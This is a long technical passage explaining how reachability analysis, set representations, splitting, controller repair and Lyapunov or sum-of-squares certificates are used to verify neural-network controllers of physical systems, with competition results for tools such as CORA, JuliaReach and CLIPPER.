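Enclosing a set in a new box at each step can make the box grow even when the set doesn't, which is called the wrapping effect. For example, if the plant turns a square of side 1 by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has side √2, the length of the square's diagonal. If a tool starts the next step from this box and the plant turns it by another 45 degrees, the next box has side 2. After eight turns, the true square is back where it started, but the box has side (√2)⁸ = 16 and 256 times the area.

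Boxing more often increases the growth. With 100 boxings per full turn, the side grows by a factor of about 370, and as the number of boxings rises the factor approaches e^(2π), or about 535.

Any oscillating system rotates its set of states in this way. In one of the competition's TORA cart problems, the starting square in position and velocity has side 0.1, the controller samples once per second, and every state variable must stay between -2 and 2 for 20 seconds. Without the rotating weight, the spring would rotate the square by one radian per second. Enclosing the rotated set in a new box at each sample would multiply the side by cos(1) + sin(1), about 1.38, and after 12 samples the box would be wider than the permitted range.

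A zonotope avoids wrapping because the tool can rotate each generator exactly. Each new error term adds generators, though, so tools regularly limit the zonotope's size by merging small generators into a box, which brings back a little wrapping. A Taylor model avoids wrapping in its polynomial part but not in its remainder, which is a box. Kochdumper and colleagues report that the remainders of Taylor models grow rapidly for this kind of problem and that the zonotope-like error terms of polynomial zonotopes prevent this growth.

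### How the four tools combine these pieces

CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for both the network and the plant. It processes the network one neuron at a time, as described by Kochdumper and colleagues. For each neuron, CORA bounds the input, replaces the activation function with a quadratic on that range, applies the quadratic to the set and adds an error bound. For a ReLU neuron with inputs between -1 and 1, the quadratic is 0.25(x + 1)², and the true output is at most 0.25 below it and never above. The narrowest band between parallel straight lines that contains the true output has thickness 0.5, which is twice as wide.

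For tanh and sigmoid neurons, CORA can fit the quadratic to ten sample points and then evaluate the error on a fine grid. As with the grid search in Rump's example, the error could be larger between grid points. CORA uses a bound on the slope to calculate how much larger it could be and adds that amount to the result, so the final error bound is proven to hold between grid points too.

The set of commands contains the same factors as the set of states, so CORA preserves the link between states and commands when it joins the two sets, and the plant analysis can use it. The main difficulty is again that the polynomials grow, because squaring one with 20 terms can produce 210. CORA limits this growth by merging terms or by using straight lines instead of quadratics in some layers.

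JuliaReach combines a Taylor-model integrator for the plant with a zonotope method for the network, so it has to convert between them in every period. The conversion in Schilling and colleagues keeps the linear part of each polynomial and encloses the rest in a box. For example, one variable might be

1.7 - 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.6x₁².

The last term lies between 0 and 0.6, so in the zonotope the expression becomes 2.0 - 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ plus an independent error of at most 0.3 in either direction. JuliaReach uses this zonotope only as input to the network. For the plant, it keeps the original Taylor model of the state and replaces only the commands, so links between state variables carry over from one period to the next.

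JuliaReach preserves the link between state and command less reliably. In the algorithm as Schilling and colleagues print it, the commands get their own variables, which would lose that link, and Kochdumper and colleagues name lost dependencies as JuliaReach's main weakness. JuliaReach still loses much less than tools that treat the plant integrator as a black box. When Schilling and colleagues compared it with NNV, one such tool, on a problem in which a network steers a unicycle, NNV's sets quickly became imprecise and it ran out of memory.

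CROWN-Reach computes linear relaxations of the network and Taylor models of the plant. In the running example, the relaxation keeps u within 0.11 of -1.632x for x between -1 and 1. If a Taylor model describes x as a polynomial in some variables, multiplying it by -1.632 and adding the error gives a description of u in the same variables. Akinwande and colleagues list CROWN-Reach among the tools that analyse network and plant separately, but Sasaki and colleagues, who include its developers, write that it combines the two kinds of bounds symbolically. Both descriptions can be true if it computes the bounds separately and then joins them. A paper with the details is still in preparation.

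immrax works differently. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2024), in *immrax*, replace the n equations of the closed loop with 2n equations, one for the lower and one for the upper end of each variable's interval. A single trajectory of this larger system, called an embedding system, then bounds all trajectories of the original. For the upper end of x₁, the equation needs a bound on x₁' only where x₁ equals that upper end, since a trajectory can't leave the box through a side without first touching it.

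With one state variable, touching a side fixes the whole state. For the running example with continuous feedback, the two ends therefore simply follow x' = x - 2 tanh(x), and the bounds are exact. With two variables, the link can get lost again. For a frictionless spring, x₁' = x₂ and x₂' = -x₁, the half-widths r₁ and r₂ obey

r₁' = r₂,  r₂' = r₁.

If they start out equal, they grow like eᵗ, which gives the factor of 535 per turn from the wrapping effect.

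immrax can reduce such losses by bounding slopes. For the Euler version of the running example near 0, it would add the plant's slope of 1.1 to the network's slope of about -0.2 before multiplying by the width of the set. Harapanahalli and colleagues call a related slope bound "vital for capturing stabilizing interactions" in closed loops. It is not always tighter. For (x₁ + x₂)² with both variables between -0.1 and 0.1, plain interval arithmetic gives [0, 0.04] and their slope bounds at best [-0.06, 0.06].

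In the 2026 competition, immrax used a second method, which encloses the states in a polytope and moves its faces with the linearised motion around a central trajectory. The faces can turn with the set, so this method addresses wrapping directly.

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) preserves linear links between the network and the plant by giving factors symbolic names that both share. It then extends this method to polynomials.

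### Encoding the loop as a mixed-integer program

All four tools push sets forward through time. OVERTVerify and OvertPoly instead write several steps of the closed loop as constraints and ask an optimiser for the largest or smallest value that a state variable can take. A ReLU neuron with output y = max(0, z) and input z between l < 0 and u > 0 becomes

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u d,  y ≤ z - l(1 - d),

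where d must be 0 or 1. With d = 1 these constraints force y = z, and with d = 0 they force y = 0, so the encoding is exact. Piecewise-linear bounds stand in for the plant's nonlinear terms. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, meaning that everything is linear but some variables must be whole numbers.

Each state and command is one variable that appears in every constraint it affects, so the program preserves how they depend on each other within and between steps. The drawback is the number of combinations, since encoding all 50 steps of the cruise controller, with its 100 ReLU neurons, takes 5,000 binary variables. Optimisers can skip most combinations, but according to Akinwande and colleagues the approach does not scale to large networks. It also cannot handle tanh and sigmoid controllers, which have no exact encoding of this kind.

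If d may take any value between 0 and 1, the four constraints reduce to y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z - l)/(u - l). These describe a triangle around the ReLU function, and a linear relaxation bounds the function with one line below and one above. Akinwande and colleagues use this connection in CLIPPER, which puts linear relaxations of the plant and the network in one joint graph so that it can express bounds in terms of the starting state. By default, CLIPPER passes a box from step to step, which takes less computation, and it uses the bounds from the joint graph only where the boxes fail to prove the claim.

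When relaxing the plant, CLIPPER bounds a term like speed times the cosine of the heading as a whole, rather than bounding each factor and combining the results. In a test on the unicycle, this took about 12 seconds instead of 88, but the reachable set had 3.3 times the volume.

### Recognising loose bounds in the output

Both failures look the same when simulated trajectories are plotted over the computed sets. The trajectories converge, but the sets keep growing. The verdict is then *unknown*. The plot suggests that the problem is in the bounds rather than the controller, but it doesn't prove this, because a few trajectories that weren't simulated could still diverge.

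A computed set can grow because the trajectories themselves spread apart. In the first calculation, the states that start between 1 and 1.1 spread from a width of 0.100 to 0.102 during the period, even though they all move towards 0. Growth alone is therefore not a sign of trouble, and it is more useful to compare the width of the computed set with the spread of the simulations at the same time.

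The enclosure's growth also tends to speed up. Doubling the width of a set roughly quadruples the gap between the two lines that bound tanh, or multiplies it by about eight near 0, and the wider gap then widens the next set. An enclosure can therefore stay close to the simulated trajectories for many steps and then grow extremely wide within a few more.

To find out why the computed sets are too wide, one can fix the command, run the tool on the plant alone, and compare the results with simulations that use the same command. If they match, the tool was probably failing to track how the command depends on the state. If the sets are still too wide, the problem is in the plant analysis. A shorter integration step or a higher order should help if the Taylor remainder is too large. If the sets grow mainly while they rotate, wrapping is the more likely cause. Akinwande and colleagues suspect that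 wrapping is why CORA was faster than CLIPPER on the unicycle and two navigation problems, where the heading turns. CLIPPER compensates for the growth of its boxes by refining more, which takes time.

Small losses of precision also matter when the specification leaves little room. On the unicycle problem, all of Schilling and colleagues' simulated trajectories reach the goal set, but only at the last moment. JuliaReach's first enclosure extended slightly beyond the goal set in one of the four state variables, so they could complete the proof only after splitting the initial set.

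## What to do when the answer is unknown

A verifier can return *unknown* for a controller that meets its specification. In the 2026 competition, CORA returned *unknown* for a double pendulum controller because its bounds were too loose, while JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach both proved that the same controller meets its specification. A verifier can also return *unknown* when a controller violates its specification, so it makes sense to look for a counterexample before spending hours on tighter bounds.

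### Search for a counterexample

A counterexample shows that the property is false, and finding one by simulation often takes only seconds. The main choice is where to start the simulations, and any violation they find still needs to be confirmed with a rigorous enclosure.

The double pendulum has two rods and two motors. Its state consists of two angles and two angular velocities, each starting between 1.0 and 1.3. Of the competition's two controllers for it, the one labelled "more robust" has to keep all four variables between -1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 seconds, and it fails. JuliaReach started from the corner of the initial set where all four variables equal 1.3 and, in 0.4 seconds of computation, proved a violation within 18 control periods, or 0.36 seconds of motion. Sasaki and colleagues report that starting from the highest values also works for a model airplane, where it leads to a violation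 within seven control periods.

The corners of the starting set are good first places to look for a violation because a deviation that is large at the start often stays large, although the worst start can also lie inside the set. In the running example, suppose the claim is that every trajectory starting between -1.92 and 1.92 stays between -2 and 2 for four time units. This is false, but only for starts more than about 1.918 from zero. A hundred random starts would usually miss them, while testing either endpoint finds a violation immediately.

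The enclosure of a suspected counterexample starts from a single point, so it usually stays thin. It refutes an avoid claim only if the whole enclosure lies in the unsafe set at some moment; partial overlap proves nothing. It refutes a reach claim only if it stays outside the goal at every moment up to the time limit. JuliaReach, like CORA, encloses its counterexamples. For CROWN-Reach, Sasaki and colleagues mention only simulations, so its *falsified* verdicts are slightly weaker evidence when no other tool confirms them.

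A search that finds no counterexample doesn't show that the claim is true. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, simulated a car controller 1,000 times without any unsafe behaviour. If the starts were random, then with 95 per cent confidence, fewer than about 0.3 per cent of all starts fail. But their reachability analysis found a possible violation after three time steps, and they could not tell whether it was a rare real failure or an effect of loose bounds.

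### Split the initial set

Splitting means cutting the initial set into smaller boxes and verifying each one separately. If every box passes, the claim holds for the whole set.

Earlier, interval arithmetic could not show that x' = x - 2 tanh(x) is negative for all x between 0.5 and 1.5, because the upper bound was 0.576. Cutting the range in half gives an upper bound of -0.023 between 1 and 1.5, which proves the claim there. Between 0.5 and 1, the upper bound is still 0.076. Cutting this half again gives upper bounds of -0.174 and -0.270, so three intervals are enough to prove the claim for the whole range.

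These are the competition results for two problems on which tools used splitting:

| Problem | Tool | Boxes | Verdict | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, ReLU controller | JuliaReach | 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 240 | verified | 66 s |
| TORA, ReLU controller | CROWN-Reach | 4 × 3 = 12 | verified | 2.9 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | JuliaReach | 2 × 2 × 3 × 6 = 72 | verified | 825 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | CROWN-Reach | 5 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 225 | verified | 67 s |
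| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | CORA | none reported | unknown | 5.6 s |

The number of boxes is a poor predictor of computation time. On the double pendulum, CROWN-Reach needed three times as many boxes as JuliaReach but took about 0.3 seconds per box, compared with 11 for JuliaReach. Boxes don't depend on one another, so a tool can also process them in parallel. CORA returned *unknown* after less than six seconds, with settings its developers had chosen to balance precision and computation time. CORA can split recursively and did so for several minutes on another problem, so this result doesn't show that it can't solve the double pendulum.

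Splitting takes much more computation when many state variables need it, because cutting each of n variables into k pieces gives kⁿ boxes. The error of linear bounds shrinks roughly with the square of a box's width, so reducing the error a hundredfold takes ten pieces per variable. This gives 10 boxes for one variable, 10,000 for four and 10¹² for twelve.

Tools therefore cut some variables more than others. A variable whose starting value is known exactly needs no cuts. On the unicycle problem, JuliaReach used 21 boxes. It cut the heading's initial range, which is only 0.01 radians wide, into seven pieces and did not cut the speed. A likely reason is that the unicycle travels more than ten metres to its goal, so a small uncertainty in heading becomes a considerable uncertainty in position.

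Splitting the initial set doesn't help much when uncertainty enters later. If a disturbance pushes the machine at every step, even a single starting state leads to a wide set of possible states. Splitting also can't complete a proof if the claim is false somewhere in the initial set. For the claim that every start between -1.92 and 1.92 returns to 0, any box that contains the unstable equilibrium near 1.915 stays undecided, however small it is. The undecided boxes still show where to look for a counterexample.

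### Refine where the error arises

CLIPPER, which Akinwande and colleagues published in September 2026, can also cut the set of states at later times, or the range of a single neuron's input. It works on the discrete-time version of the closed loop, in these steps:

1. Unroll the loop into one graph, with a copy of the plant and the controller for each time step. Five seconds of the cruise-control problem give 50 copies.
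2. Put a linear function below and another above each nonlinear part of the graph, in the plant as well as in the network.
3. Propagate these bounds through the graph to the quantity in the specification. If they prove the claim, this subproblem is finished. If a counterexample turns up, stop and report it.
4. Otherwise, score every possible cut by how strongly the final bound responds to the state or neuron in question, and choose the cut with the highest score.
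5. Make the cut, add both halves to the list of open subproblems, and return to step 3. The claim is verified when the list is empty.

For the plant's bounds in step 2, CLIPPER starts from a grid of points with a safe lower and upper value at each. For example, for sin(x) between 0 and 2, with grid points at 0, 1 and 2, the lower values are 0, 0.841 and 0.909, and straight lines between them stay below the curve. Subtracting a line with slope 0.4 from these values leaves 0, 0.441 and 0.109. The smallest is 0, so the line 0.4x lies below sin(x) over the whole range. This works for any slope, so CLIPPER can search for the one that gives the tightest bound. Cutting the range at x = 1 raises the line on the right half to 0.4x + 0.109, and a new slope can tighten it further.

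A state cut divides the trajectories by the value of one variable at one time, such as a unicycle's heading at step 15. Every trajectory falls on one side or the other, so proving the claim for each side proves it for all of them. A cut at step 0 is ordinary splitting of the initial set. After a later cut, CLIPPER recomputes the sets for all following steps separately for each half. A neuron cut instead divides the range of a neuron's input. The natural place to cut a ReLU neuron is zero, because the function is exactly linear on either side.

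The printed algorithm has no time limit, so it could run forever on a claim that is barely true. In practice a user has to set a limit, and reaching it gives *unknown* again.

Akinwande and colleagues tested the value of later cuts by comparing the full method with a version that cuts only the initial set. Both versions stopped at 96 subproblems.

| Problem | Cuts allowed | Time | Volume of final set |
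|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | at any step | 108 s | 5.40 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Unicycle | initial set only | 86 s | 7.39 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Attitude control | at any step | 2,619 s | 2.71 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Attitude control | initial set only | 2,272 s | 4.53 × 10⁻⁷ |

Without the later cuts, the final sets have 1.4 times the volume in the problem with four variables and 1.7 times in the one with six. Volume multiplies the widths of all the variables, so each width is on average only 8 or 9 per cent larger. The later cuts also took 25 and 15 per cent more time. The comparison covers only volumes, so it doesn't show that later cuts turn an *unknown* into a proof.

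The same correction applies to CLIPPER's faster way of bounding the unicycle's nonlinear terms. It produced a set with 3.3 times the volume, but each width was only about 35 per cent larger on average.

CLIPPER never chose a neuron cut on the competition's problems. Akinwande and colleagues explain that most of the error that matters comes from bounding the plant, since these controllers are small. They give good evidence for this in the unicycle problem, whose controller has 500 ReLU neurons. On the first pass, only seven of them had inputs that could be either positive or negative. The other 493 act as exactly linear functions and cause no error, so cutting them would not help. An engineer with a similar problem would probably gain more from tighter bounds on the plant than from a more precise network verifier.

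The evidence is weaker for larger networks. Akinwande and colleagues also applied CLIPPER to a car that brakes for an obstacle, a problem from Cai, Fan and Bak (2025) in which the controller works from generated camera images. Cai and colleagues had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 undecided. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these. The plant's equations are linear here, so bounding them causes no error, yet the scoring rule still never selected a neuron cut. Akinwande and colleagues expect the remaining 2,752 cells to need such cuts. The absence of neuron cuts may therefore reflect a weakness in the scoring rule, and does not by itself show that the error comes from the plant.

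One argument for the braking car requires no network analysis. The controller cannot command a negative braking force, and drag slows the car even without braking. A cell is therefore safe if the distance to the obstacle is greater than the distance the car could travel under drag alone. Such an argument is worth looking for before starting a long computation, because it holds for any controller with the same output limits.

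### Train a controller that is easier to verify

If refinement takes too long, one can change the controller. The competition's navigation problem tests how much this helps by comparing two controllers. A robot starts near the point (3, 3) and must reach a square around the origin after six seconds without hitting an obstacle in between. One controller was trained with standard reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network to increase a reward. The other has the same architecture but was trained using sets of states.

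| Tool | Standard controller | Controller trained on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s, 640 boxes | 22 s, 25 boxes |
| JuliaReach | not verified | 7.6 s |
| immrax (continuous feedback) | no result reported | 33 s, 225 boxes |

Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the training method. At each step, they surround the current state with a small zonotope of radius ε and compute an enclosure of all the commands that the network could give for it. Training then increases

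predicted reward - (η/ε) × log(width of the command set),

where η sets the strength of the penalty. (With several commands, the logarithms of their widths add up.) A network trained in this way reacts less to small changes in its input, so the true set of commands shrinks along with the error in its enclosure.

The benefit appears in several tools, but its size varies. Verification became about 180 times faster in CORA and only six times faster in CROWN-Reach. On the discrete-time version, CLIPPER's time fell from 865 to 106 seconds, a factor of eight. Wendl and colleagues built their method in CORA and trained with zonotopes, which may explain why CORA gains the most. The competition compares just one pair of networks, so these speedups may not be typical.

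In further experiments with five training runs per method, Wendl and colleagues verified their controllers for state perturbations up to nine times as large as those other controllers tolerated. Training against individual worst-case perturbations, a common way to make networks robust, did not improve the verified bounds over standard training.

The penalty works against the slope that makes the controller useful, as the running example shows. For small x, the command -k tanh(x) has a slope of -k, so the width of the command set is proportional to k. Reducing the gain k from 2 to 1.2 makes the set 40 per cent narrower. When a tool bounds plant and network separately, the enclosure then grows by a factor of 1.22 per step of 0.1 instead of 1.30. But small deviations die out at a rate of 0.2 instead of 1, and the controller recovers only from tilts up to about 0.79 instead of 1.915. If k is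 below 1, the controller no longer stabilises the plant at all.

Wendl and colleagues observed this trade-off in practice. Their most robust controller for a quadrotor that moves only up and down flies more slowly and reaches its goal later than the standard one. With small perturbations or none, such controllers can perform worse than standard ones. Training also takes longer. On the navigation task, ten training rounds took 4.4 seconds instead of 2.4. A variant that also propagates sets through the network that predicts the reward took 12.4 seconds.

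Such training gives no guarantee, so the finished controller still has to pass verification. The same is true of *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025), which computes reachable sets during every training iteration and penalises their volume. Without this penalty, the controller often seemed from samples to keep the state near the goal, but the bounds were too loose to prove it. The penalties are soft, so training can trade them against other aims, and the resulting controller may not meet its specification. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) calls the use of reachability analysis in training "relatively underexplored" compared with its use in verification.

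### Repair the controller instead of retraining it

ReachECO, a method by Kresse and colleagues, changes a controller only where verification fails, whereas retraining changes it everywhere and can introduce new failures. The method requires a controller that divides the states into finitely many cells and gives one fixed command in each. When an enclosure reaches the unsafe set, ReachECO tries other commands in the cell where the failure occurs. If none helps, the mistake happened earlier, so it goes back one step and tries again. If two failures require different commands in the same cell, a solver looks for a combination of commands that fixes both.

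For the car controller that had passed 1,000 simulations, ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the result passed verification. If the original controller failed verification only because the bounds were loose, these changes made it possible to verify without making it safer.

Kresse and colleagues also compared repair with retraining on five cruise controllers. Given in advance the states from which a crash is unavoidable, ReachECO produced verified controllers in two seconds and changed about 8 per cent of the cells. Retraining on the failures also produced verified controllers, but it took 25 seconds and changed about 97 per cent. When the methods were given only the states that count as a crash, ReachECO still succeeded, while another retraining method, applied to ordinary ReLU networks, produced no controller that was safe in every simulation. Repair raised the average reward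 from 2,434 to 3,861. ReachECO has so far worked only on systems with few state variables, and it doesn't apply directly to ordinary networks, which don't have these cells.

### Prove a weaker claim

When nothing else works, one can shrink the initial set until the proof succeeds. Unlike splitting, this leaves some of the original starting states uncovered, so the result is weaker. JuliaReach could not verify a spacecraft docking problem as stated, but it succeeded after the ranges of both initial velocities were halved, which leaves a quarter of the original volume. Sasaki and colleagues list the original problem as *unknown* and mention the proof for the smaller set separately. This is better practice than listing such a proof as *verified*, as in CORA's table for the cart-pole.

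A weaker claim, which covers a smaller set of initial states, can be enough if the operator can ensure that the machine always starts in that set. Otherwise, the excluded states may include the ones where the controller fails. In the running example, shrinking the initial set from ±1.92 to ±1.9 makes a false claim of convergence true, but the excluded states include every start that escapes.

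## Proving behaviour for all time

An enclosure computed for five seconds bounds the state only during those five seconds. A proof for all time is possible if the enclosure at some time T lies inside the initial set. Every trajectory is then back among the states from which the computation started, so the same result covers each later period of T seconds without further computation. The state therefore always stays within the sets computed for the first T seconds.

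This works only if the equations do not depend explicitly on time. With sample-and-hold control, T must also be a whole number of control periods. Finally, the state must be able to return to its starting region. The cruise controller's state includes each car's position along the road, which keeps increasing, so an engineer would first have to rewrite the problem in terms of the gap between the cars.

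Tight enclosures matter here too. In the Euler version of the running example, the enclosure from the linear relaxation shrinks and passes the check after one step, while the enclosure from separate bounds keeps growing and never passes.

Vieira, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *Morse Graphs*, call a set an attracting block if the motion over a fixed time carries it into its own interior. They say the system will not escape from such a set, but the definition guarantees this only at whole multiples of that time. Take a lightly damped spring and a long, thin set of positions and velocities around its rest state. After half a cycle the set has shrunk and lies inside its original outline, but after a quarter of a cycle it lies across that outline and extends beyond it. The sets the motion produces between those multiples must therefore avoid the unsafe states as well.

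With continuous feedback, checking the boundary can be enough. In the running example, x' is about -0.31 at 1.5 and 0.31 at -1.5, so the state moves inwards at both ends and no trajectory leaves the interval, which makes it an invariant set. With several state variables, the boundary is a surface that a tool has to cover with cells. Neither check proves that trajectories converge.

### Lyapunov functions

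A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each state, like an energy. It is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. Suppose that, for some level c, the sublevel set of all states with V(x) ≤ c is bounded, and that V decreases along trajectories everywhere in this set except at the equilibrium. A trajectory that starts in the set can't leave, because V would have to rise above c, and it converges to the equilibrium. The proof covers all time, although the computer only checks an inequality at each state in the set and doesn't follow any trajectories.

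For the running example, V = x² works. Its rate of change is

V' = 2x x' = 2x(x - 2 tanh(x)),

so for positive x, V decreases exactly where x' is negative. The negative side follows by symmetry.

Interval arithmetic can't prove this near 0. On a cell from a to b, the upper bound for x' is b - 2 tanh(a). If a is 0, the bound is b, which is positive however small the cell is. If a is small and positive, the bound is negative only if b is less than about 2a. Each new cell therefore covers at most about half the remaining distance to 0, so covering the whole stretch would take infinitely many cells.

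The slope of x', which earlier ruled out other equilibria near 0, settles this neighbourhood too. The slope is 2 tanh²(x) - 1, which is negative for x up to 0.88, so x' falls from 0 at x = 0 and stays negative up to there. Four cells cover the next stretch:

| Cell | 2 tanh(lower end), rounded down | Upper bound for x' |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 to 1.41 | 1.4128 | -0.0028 |
| 1.41 to 1.77 | 1.7749 | -0.0049 |
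| 1.77 to 1.88 | 1.8872 | -0.0072 |
| 1.88 to 1.90 | 1.9089 | -0.0089 |

Every trajectory that starts with |x| up to 1.90 therefore converges to 0. The region of attraction ends at the unstable equilibrium near 1.915, so the certified region covers 99 per cent of it. A fifth cell could extend the certified region to 1.912. Each further cell reduces the remaining distance to about a sixth of its previous value, but no finite number of cells reaches the equilibrium.

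The same V works with sample-and-hold of period h. V decreases from one sample to the next when the new state lies strictly between -x and x. For positive x, the new state is below x when x < 2 tanh(x), as before, and above -x whenever h is below ln 3, the stability limit found earlier. V therefore certifies the region up to 1.90 for every such period.

### Two gaps in a Lyapunov proof

Checking that V decreases on some set is not enough. Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025), in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, give a counterexample with the unstable system that doubles x at every step. The function

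V = (x² - 4)²/5

is positive and decreases at every step that starts between -0.5 and 0.5, apart from 0 itself. But its value is 3.2 at 0 and about 2.8 at 0.5, so it decreases because the state is running away. The missing check is that a sublevel set around the equilibrium lies inside the tested set. None does here, since V is zero at 2 and -2, and every sublevel set contains these two states.

This second check usually makes the certified region smaller than the tested one. If the tested set is a square and V is the squared distance from its centre, the largest circle inside the square covers 79 per cent of it. The largest ball inside a cube covers only 8 per cent of it in six dimensions and 0.25 per cent in ten. Trajectories that start in the corners may well converge too, but V doesn't prove that they do.

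The other gap is at the equilibrium, where the decrease in V shrinks to zero and bounds of any nonzero width cannot confirm it. Some methods leave a small ball around the equilibrium out of the check. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) do this in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* and acknowledge that it does not establish asymptotic stability. Their theorem about the certified region assumes that V decreases at every state except the equilibrium, so a check that omits the ball does not by itself prove the convergence that defines the region.

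In the running example, a check that leaves a hole around 0 can miss a small constant error in the controller. Suppose the controller outputs u = -2 tanh(x) + 0.001. The four cells still pass, and so would a check of everything between 0.01 and 0.88, but 0 is no longer an equilibrium and the state settles at about 0.001. This may not matter for a machine. The correct claim is then that the state enters a small neighbourhood and stays there. This needs a separate proof that the neighbourhood, or a slightly larger sublevel set, is invariant.

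Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, close the gap much as the slope argument did. Outside a small ball, they use an SMT solver, a program that searches for a state violating the condition and can prove that none exists. Inside the ball, where such solvers are too conservative, they analyse the linearised system. They also note that these solvers need a bounded region. With functions such as sine and tanh, the question over all of space is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it in every case.

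### Lyapunov functions that are neural networks

The sublevel sets of a quadratic V are ellipsoids, which may fit the true region poorly. A neural network can represent more flexible shapes, and one can build in some of the conditions. For example, Ledesma Martin and Pauli consider

V(x) = ReLU(g(x) - g(0)) + ε(|x₁| + ... + |xₙ|),

where g is a network and ε is a small positive number. This V is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere whatever the weights are, so only the decrease remains to be proved. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) instead adds a network to a quadratic term and verifies the sum with an SMT solver.

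Training usually adjusts the controller and V together. Ledesma Martin and Pauli first teach the controller to imitate a classical linear one, because starting from random weights often fails. They then train V for that controller, and finally train both. They periodically search for states where V increases and add them to the training data. The verifier divides the region into cells and uses a mixed-integer program to bound the largest possible change in V in each cell. If every cell passes, they enlarge the region ring by ring without retraining.

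A search for individual bad states removes visible violations but does nothing to make the bounds tight. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, therefore train on boxes of states:

1. Divide the region of interest into boxes.
2. For each box, compute an upper bound on how badly any state in it could violate the Lyapunov condition.
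3. Adjust the weights of the controller and V to push these bounds below zero.
4. Split every box that still fails, choosing the variable whose split reduces the training loss most, and repeat from step 2.
5. Give the final boxes to the verifier α,β-CROWN, which splits any undecided ones further.

Their condition applies in discrete time and requires V to shrink by at least a fixed fraction at each step. It also requires the next state to remain in the region of interest, because a discrete trajectory can jump across a boundary. Training also has to reward a large certified region, because otherwise the networks could satisfy the condition with an almost empty sublevel set.

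The table gives some of their results. The last column is the certified volume divided by the volume of the region of interest. They estimated the certified volume by counting grid points.

| System | State variables | Training | Verification | Share certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 1.7 min | 1.8 s | 88% |
| Vehicle following a path, small torque | 2 | 14.9 min | 3.6 s | 39% |
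| Pole on a cart | 4 | 49 min | 2.7 s | 8% |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 1.5 h | 49 s | 1.0% |
| Same, with estimated state | 8 | 2.0 h | 0.8 h | 0.11% |

In the last row, the controller receives only some measurements, and the errors in estimating the rest count as state variables. The percentages are small partly because of the number of dimensions. A box with 46 per cent of the width in each of six directions has 1 per cent of the volume, and the percentage in the last row corresponds to a width of 43 per cent in each direction.

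The best earlier method, by Yang and colleagues, took 8.9 hours to verify the eight-variable system. Shi and colleagues certified a region with 164 times the volume, which is a little less than twice as wide in each direction. The verifier needed the training boxes, and without them it had not finished after 12 hours. Even with them, it examined 2.7 billion subregions, compared with 154 million for the six-variable quadrotor. Shi and colleagues say the main limitation of their work and its predecessors is that they handle only low-dimensional systems.

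Their training method is also the source of a problem in the yearly competition for network verifiers, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Tools must prove that V decreases in rings between two of its levels. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the problem and, to avoid trigonometric functions, replaced the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network trained to approximate its motion. A proof therefore applies to this approximation, and extending it to the quadrotor requires a bound on the approximation error. In the running example, an error of 0.013 in x' would be enough to reverse the motion at 1.90.

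### Sum-of-squares certificates

A polynomial that equals a sum of squares can never be negative. This gives a way to prove the Lyapunov inequality without cutting the region into cells. In the running example, write y for tanh(x). For x between -1.5 and 1.5, y always lies between 0.6x and x, so the product (y - 0.6x)(x - y) is never negative. The following identity holds for all x and y:

x(2y - x) = 5(y - 0.6x)² + 5(y - 0.6x)(x - y) + 0.2x².

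Anyone can check the equation by multiplying out. The first term on the right is a square, and the second is never negative in this range, so the left side is at least 0.2x². Since V' equals minus twice the left side, V' ≤ -0.4V. This proves that the system converges from every starting value up to 1.5 and that V shrinks exponentially at a rate of at least 0.4.

For larger systems, a solver finds V and the multipliers, such as the 5 in this identity, by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation. The decimals it returns satisfy the identity only approximately, so a strict proof must also show that the remaining error does not invalidate the conclusion.

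The result depends on how well polynomials describe the neurons. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025), in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, use an exact description of a ReLU neuron with input z and output y:

y ≥ 0,  y - z ≥ 0,  y(y - z) = 0.

Tanh satisfies no polynomial equation, so polynomials can only enclose it between bounds. As an illustration, Detailleur and colleagues give a simple enclosure in which y = tanh(x) lies between -1 and 1 and between 0 and x. This is useless on its own in the running example because it allows y = 0, which corresponds to a controller that does nothing, and no certificate can prove that the plant is stable without control. The tighter lower limit of 0.6x made the proof above possible. Detailleur and colleagues also offer a substitute for tanh that has similar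 properties and an exact polynomial description, but the description is exact only if the controller itself uses the substitute.

The optimisation problem grows quickly. The method lists the states, neuron outputs and commands at two successive steps, so a loop with six state variables, 100 neurons and one command has 214 such quantities. A general quadratic expression in them has about 23,000 coefficients. For a sum of squares of such quadratics, the solver needs a matrix with about 270 million different entries unless it can exploit some structure.

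### Contraction

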